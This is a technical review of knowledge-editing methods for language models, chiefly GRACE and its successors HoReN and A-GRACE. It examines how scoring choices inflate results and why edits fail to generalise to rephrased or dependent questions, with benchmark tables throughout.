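*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the WISE paper (Wang and colleagues) among those that score with teacher forcing and count matching tokens. The formula in the WISE paper describes a whole-answer match, but its numbers look like token counts, since the unedited LLaMA-2-7B already scores 0.36. GRACE's generalization score after a single edit is also 0.36, so it may reflect no successful transfer at all.

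*HoReN* describes a stricter procedure in which the model generates an answer token by token. The scoring then cuts that answer to the length of the correct one and counts the tokens that match. This avoids teacher forcing, but it still ignores anything the model adds after the right answer. Perplexity, the measure in both biography tests, conditions on the correct earlier tokens. A perplexity of 7.14 therefore doesn't show that GPT2-XL would write the corrected sentence on its own.

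Yang and colleagues, who did not propose an editor of their own, changed one part of the scoring at a time. They used single edits to Llama-3-8b and 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from public question sets. In their test, they prompted the model with the instruction "Please answer the question", followed by the question in a question-and-answer layout.

| Prompt | Earlier answer tokens | Where the answer ends | GRACE | ROME | MEMIT |
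| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | Correct ones | Target length | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Question only | Model's own | Target length | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.929 |
| With instruction | Correct ones | Target length | 0.412 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| With instruction | Model's own | Target length | 0.036 | 0.851 | 0.786 |
| Question only | Model's own | Where the model stops | 0.301 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
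| With instruction | Model's own | Where the model stops | 0.000 | 0.556 | 0.529 |

(In the last two rows, another language model judged whether the answer was correct.)

Teacher forcing by itself made almost no difference to GRACE when the test repeated the edited question exactly, so it probably does not explain GRACE's high reliability in the two later comparisons. The added instruction lowered GRACE's score far more, to 0.412 with teacher forcing and to nearly zero when the model had to rely on its own tokens. ROME and MEMIT lost much less.

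All three editors did worse when generation ran until the model stopped on its own, because edited models often continue past the right answer. One answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Training each edit with an end marker might fix some of this, so it is a less basic failure than missing the question.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in sequence, but their results for GRACE disagree with the others. Even with conventional scoring, its reliability on zsRE was 0.32 on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.26 on Llama-3-8b, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 0.93 on LLaMA-2-7B and *HoReN* reports 0.99 on LLaMA-3 8B. Single edits scored 0.99 or more on the same two models, so the values themselves had trained well. The low scores almost equal GRACE's scores on rephrased questions after just one edit, 0.32 and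 0.26, as one would expect if hardly any entry still applied after 1,000 edits and the original model was answering nearly everything. Shrinking radii or a software fault could cause this, but the published scores are not enough to determine which.

Under the realistic scoring, where the model is given an instruction and generates until it stops naturally, no editor had both high accuracy and high locality after 1,000 sequential edits on QAEdit. GRACE kept a locality of 1.00 but answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. ROME and MEMIT answered 0.2% or less. Plain fine-tuning answered between 23% and 53%, but its locality fell to 0.20 or lower.

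## Why edits often miss rephrased questions

GRACE gives a rephrased question the corrected answer only if the question's activation falls within the radius of the right entry. This happened often in the 2023 tests on T5, but almost never in later tests on larger text generators.

### The held-out rephrasings of 2023

Hartvigsen and colleagues took 1,000 zsRE questions with ten wordings each and split the wordings at random into two halves, one for editing and one for testing only. They ran the editing half through T5 until GRACE had made 3,000 edits, and after each edit they scored the model on all the held-out wordings. They repeated this with different initial radii and with the codebook in different blocks of T5.

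The held-out score rose steadily as edits accumulated. Some of that rise was inevitable, because GRACE had not yet corrected most of the tested facts at the start. Generalization also varied by block: edits in blocks 2 and 4 generalized well, those in block 0 did worse, and those in block 6 did not carry over to new wordings at all when the radius was small. A distance-based lookup needs a layer that places questions with the same meaning close together, and the middle blocks seem to do this best. They also needed fewer keys, because more wordings could share an entry.

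A larger initial radius also raised the held-out score, although increasing it beyond 6 made no further difference. But with a larger radius, more of T5's original questions fell within range of some entry, and the model answered them less accurately.

In T5, edits missed rephrased questions mainly because the questions matched no codebook entry, not because the stored values were wrong. In a separate run of 1,000 inputs, the team edited block 4 and recorded after each edit which entry, if any, each held-out question matched. With an initial radius of 0.1, 60% of these questions eventually matched an entry, but the codebook grew to 547 entries. The questions that matched mostly got the right answer. The other 40% matched nothing, so the original model answered them.

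### Why later scores were close to zero

After 1,000 edits to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, GRACE's generalization scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. The T5 results came from different tests, so these scores do not contradict them.

In the T5 test, about five wordings of each question were among the possible edits, so a held-out wording had several chances to fall near one that GRACE had already corrected. In the later tests, GRACE corrects one wording of each fact and is then tested on another. The number of wordings also affects each entry's radius, because edits with other wordings of the same fact expand it, while edits for different facts mostly collide with the entry and shrink it.

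The models also differ in architecture. T5 has an encoder, which processes the whole question before a separate decoder writes the answer, and GRACE took its keys from the encoder. LLaMA and Mistral have only a decoder, which predicts text one token at a time.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also tuned the initial radius for each task, while *HoReN* used a radius of 1 for every model. Tuning alone would probably not have fixed the later scores, because Wang and colleagues tried radii up to 500 without success.

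Shrinking radii are only part of the explanation, because most rephrasings were probably out of range from the start. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B scored no better on rephrased questions than the unedited model's 0.36 even after a single edit, when there were no other entries to collide with.

The score then fell to 0.16 after ten edits and 0.08 after 1,000. If the rephrased questions had matched no entries, the original model would have answered them and the score should have stayed near 0.36, so some of them probably matched another fact's entry. Locality could still be perfect because the unrelated questions came from a different dataset, Natural Questions, and look quite different from zsRE questions.

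### The final token's activation

Wang and colleagues suspect that the final token's activation, which GRACE usually compares with the keys in a text generator, poorly represents the whole question's meaning. For example, two of their test questions, "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", mean the same thing but end differently. They cite GRACE's better generalization in T5's encoder as evidence. However, T5 also differs from LLaMA in size and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the final token.

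Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing for LLMs4Code*, measured the distances in CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for programming. For each of several short requests for Python code, they had another language model write a rephrasing, and they picked a similar-sounding request that called for different code. The distances to the rephrasings and to the different requests overlapped so heavily that no fixed radius could separate them. In one example, the different request was closer to the original than the rephrasing was. GRACE produced exactly the right code for 0.03% of rephrasings, compared with 0.02% for the unedited model.

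Averaging the activations of many tokens did little by itself to solve this problem. When Li and colleagues used the average over all tokens as the key, CodeLlama's score stayed at 0.03%. In *HoReN*'s tests on LLaMA-3.1 8B, GRACE scored 0.07 with the average of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens, compared with 0.05 in its usual form.

### The length of the activation

*HoReN* offers a different explanation, which is that GRACE's distance mixes up the direction of an activation with its length. For a query $q$ and a key $k$ at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the squared Euclidean distance is

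$$\|q-k\|^2 = (\|q\|-\|k\|)^2 + 2\,\|q\|\,\|k\|\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first term depends only on the two lengths. If two activations point in the same direction but have lengths 10 and 12, they are 2 apart, so a radius of 1 around either one misses the other. According to *HoReN*, the direction identifies the fact, while the activation's length varies with the wording and length of the prompt.

*HoReN*'s editor therefore scales all keys and queries to length 1. A query matches the key with the highest cosine similarity if that similarity exceeds a threshold. For LLaMA-3.1 8B the threshold is 0.85, or an angle of about 32 degrees. The threshold is the same for every entry and does not shrink when edits conflict.

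Before matching, the editor also moves the query slightly toward the keys it resembles. With the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$, it computes

$$p = \text{softmax}(\beta\, qK^T), \qquad q' = \text{normalize}\big((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\text{normalize}(pK)\big)$$

The weights $p$ add up to 1 and are largest for the keys most similar to the query. $\beta = 20$ concentrates them on the closest keys, and $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps the query's move small. If one key is much more similar to the query than the others, the query moves toward it. If many keys are about equally similar, the query moves toward their average and gets little closer to any one of them. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, models of memory in which a noisy pattern settles into a stored one.

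An ablation that adds the parts of the method one at a time gave these results after 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1 8B. All three versions average the last 60% of tokens.

| Matching rule | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE's Euclidean distance | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Direction only | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Direction only, after moving the query | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

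This is strong evidence that better matching can fix most of the problem on zsRE, but weaker evidence about why GRACE's own matching fails. The team says it held the matching threshold fixed, but rescaling the vectors changes which inputs fall within that threshold. Some of the gain from 0.07 to 0.33 may therefore come from looser matching.

It is similarly unclear how much the move itself is needed for the jump from 0.33 to 0.93, because the ablation did not tune a separate threshold for the direction-only rule. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the move can turn a query by at most 6.4 degrees. For example, a query 35 degrees from its key has a cosine of 0.82 and misses the threshold. The move reduces the angle to just under 32 degrees, and the query matches. Any rephrasing that matches only after the move was therefore already close to matching, and a somewhat lower threshold might have caught many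 of the same questions.

The move can also reduce locality. Without the scaling to length 1, it reduced locality to 0.07. Repeating the move also lowered locality, from about 0.95 after two moves to about 0.6 after four and 0.07 after eight, because repeated moves carry every query to a stored key, even an unrelated one.

The choice of tokens also matters. With the rest of *HoReN*'s method in place, averaging only the last 10–30% of tokens limited generalization to 0.47–0.67. Averaging 80% or more reduced locality to 0.74–0.84, probably because many prompts begin with similar words. The two explanations are therefore compatible. The final token contains too little information about the question, and Euclidean distance makes poor use of the information in a longer stretch of tokens.

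### When a larger radius can help

Suppose that a rephrasing lies at distance $r$ from the key and the nearest unrelated input lies at distance $u$. A radius $\epsilon$ covers the first and excludes the second only if

$$r < \epsilon \le u$$

If the rephrasing is closer to the stored key than the unrelated input is, a larger radius can help until it also reaches the unrelated input. If the unrelated input is closer, any radius that reaches the rephrasing also covers the unrelated input, which then gets the wrong answer unless it is nearer to another key. The user also sets one initial radius for all entries, so a value that suits one fact may be too wide for another. T5's middle blocks left a wide enough gap for a larger radius to help with many questions, but in CodeLlama the distances overlapped too much.

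The size of the gap depends on which unrelated inputs the test includes. *WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 500,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, with locality questions about the same subjects as the edits. After 1,000 edits from this benchmark to LLaMA-3.1 8B, *HoReN*'s editor scored 0.75 on generalization and 0.65 on locality, compared with 0.93 and 0.99 on zsRE. Its near-perfect locality on zsRE is therefore due in large part to easy test questions.

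### Learning a new measure of similarity

If the distances overlap, another option is to train a network that rearranges the activations. Li and colleagues did this with A-GRACE, their modified version of GRACE. It averages the activations of all the tokens and passes the result through a small two-layer network, which outputs a key of 256 numbers. The network trains on pairs of inputs, using the loss

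$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[y_n d_n^2 + (1-y_n)\max(m-d_n,\,0)^2\Big]$$

$d_n$ is the distance between the two keys in pair $n$, and the label $y_n$ is 1 if the inputs mean the same and 0 if they do not. Training pulls keys together when their inputs mean the same, and otherwise pushes them apart until their distance reaches the margin $m$. For code-writing requests the margin was 1.3, slightly larger than GRACE's initial radius of 1.

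The table shows CodeLlama's results as percentages of exact matches. "Similar inputs" resemble the edited input but have a different meaning, and their score is the percentage of outputs that match the unedited model's.

| Task | Editor | Edited inputs | Rephrasings | Similar inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | GRACE | 93.67 | 0.03 | 92.89 |
| Writing code | A-GRACE | 93.57 | 64.54 | 37.46 |
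| Describing code | GRACE | 99.63 | 11.46 | 91.85 |
| Describing code | A-GRACE | 99.69 | 97.05 | 91.15 |

Li and colleagues conclude that A-GRACE improves generalization without significantly affecting anything else. This holds when the model describes code but not when it writes code, where A-GRACE changed the output for more than half of the similar requests. The description task is easier because each rephrased input is the same program with some variables renamed.

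Both parts of A-GRACE were necessary. When the network received only the final token's activation, CodeLlama matched 0.04% of rephrased code-writing requests. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the final token carries too little information about meaning.

Unlike GRACE, A-GRACE needs example edits with rephrasings and contrasting inputs. Li and colleagues trained its network on half of their benchmark and tested it on the other half.

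A later test suggests that the learned measure can also fail badly as edits accumulate. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, invented changes to 140 Python functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple`. They edited three code models to use the new versions, then tested them on problems that the unedited models could solve with the original functions. They ran the programs the models wrote, and a model passed a problem if at least one of its five attempts passed all the tests.

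After a single edit, A-GRACE did no better than GRACE on new problems involving the changed function. After successive edits, it collapsed on two of the three models:

| Model | GRACE, changed functions | A-GRACE, changed functions | GRACE, other problems | A-GRACE, other problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| CodeQwen | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

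A-GRACE leaves the model's weights frozen, so it can harm the model's answers to unrelated problems only by applying stored values to them. A score of zero therefore suggests that nearly every prompt matched some entry. The network may have learned distances that did not generalize to these longer programming problems. GRACE was much more stable, but this may partly be because its entries seldom apply to new prompts.

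### Storing the correction as text

A system can also store each correction as text, find the stored facts that best match a question, and add them to the prompt. Thede and colleagues tested this kind of retrieval on *WikiBigEdit*. Across about 500,000 facts, it answered 78.64% of rephrased questions correctly.

They did not test GRACE. *HoReN* later ran it on 1,000 edits from the same benchmark, using a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GRACE scored 0.07 on rephrasings. The models and the number of edits differ, so the results can't be compared precisely, but the gap is very large.

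Text retrieval has two likely advantages over GRACE. It can find matches with a model trained to compare the meanings of texts, while GRACE relies on distances between activations at one layer of the edited model, which wasn't trained for that purpose. A bad match may also do less harm, because the model can ignore an irrelevant sentence in its prompt, whereas GRACE overwrites the layer's output with a vector trained to produce one answer.

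However, retrieval helped little with questions that join two facts, such as "Where was the architect of the Queen Victoria Building born?" The model has to identify the architect and then recall or look up that person's birthplace. A stored sentence about who designed the building supplies only the architect's name.

### Facts that follow from an edit

GRACE has the same difficulty in a more severe form, and better matching would not solve it. In the pandemic example that Hartvigsen and colleagues give as a limitation of GRACE, the question about the second-to-last pandemic is similar to the edited question about the latest one, so a wide enough radius could cover both. GRACE would then apply the stored value for "COVID", which is also wrong, since the answer should now be swine flu. Unlike a rephrasing, a question about a consequence of an edit usually needs a different answer from the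 edited question. The model would have to work out that answer from the correction, but GRACE's value is trained only to produce the edited question's answer.

The programming tests by Chhetri and colleagues show the same problem. Renaming a function should change every program that calls it, but each edit trains on one program. Many of the successes after single edits came from programs that avoided the changed function. On a set of problems that CodeLlama would normally have solved with the function, GRACE passed 41%, but only 13% with programs that used the new version correctly. On problems that could only be solved with the function, GRACE passed between 10% and 20%, depending on the model, and no editor passed more than 20% on any model.
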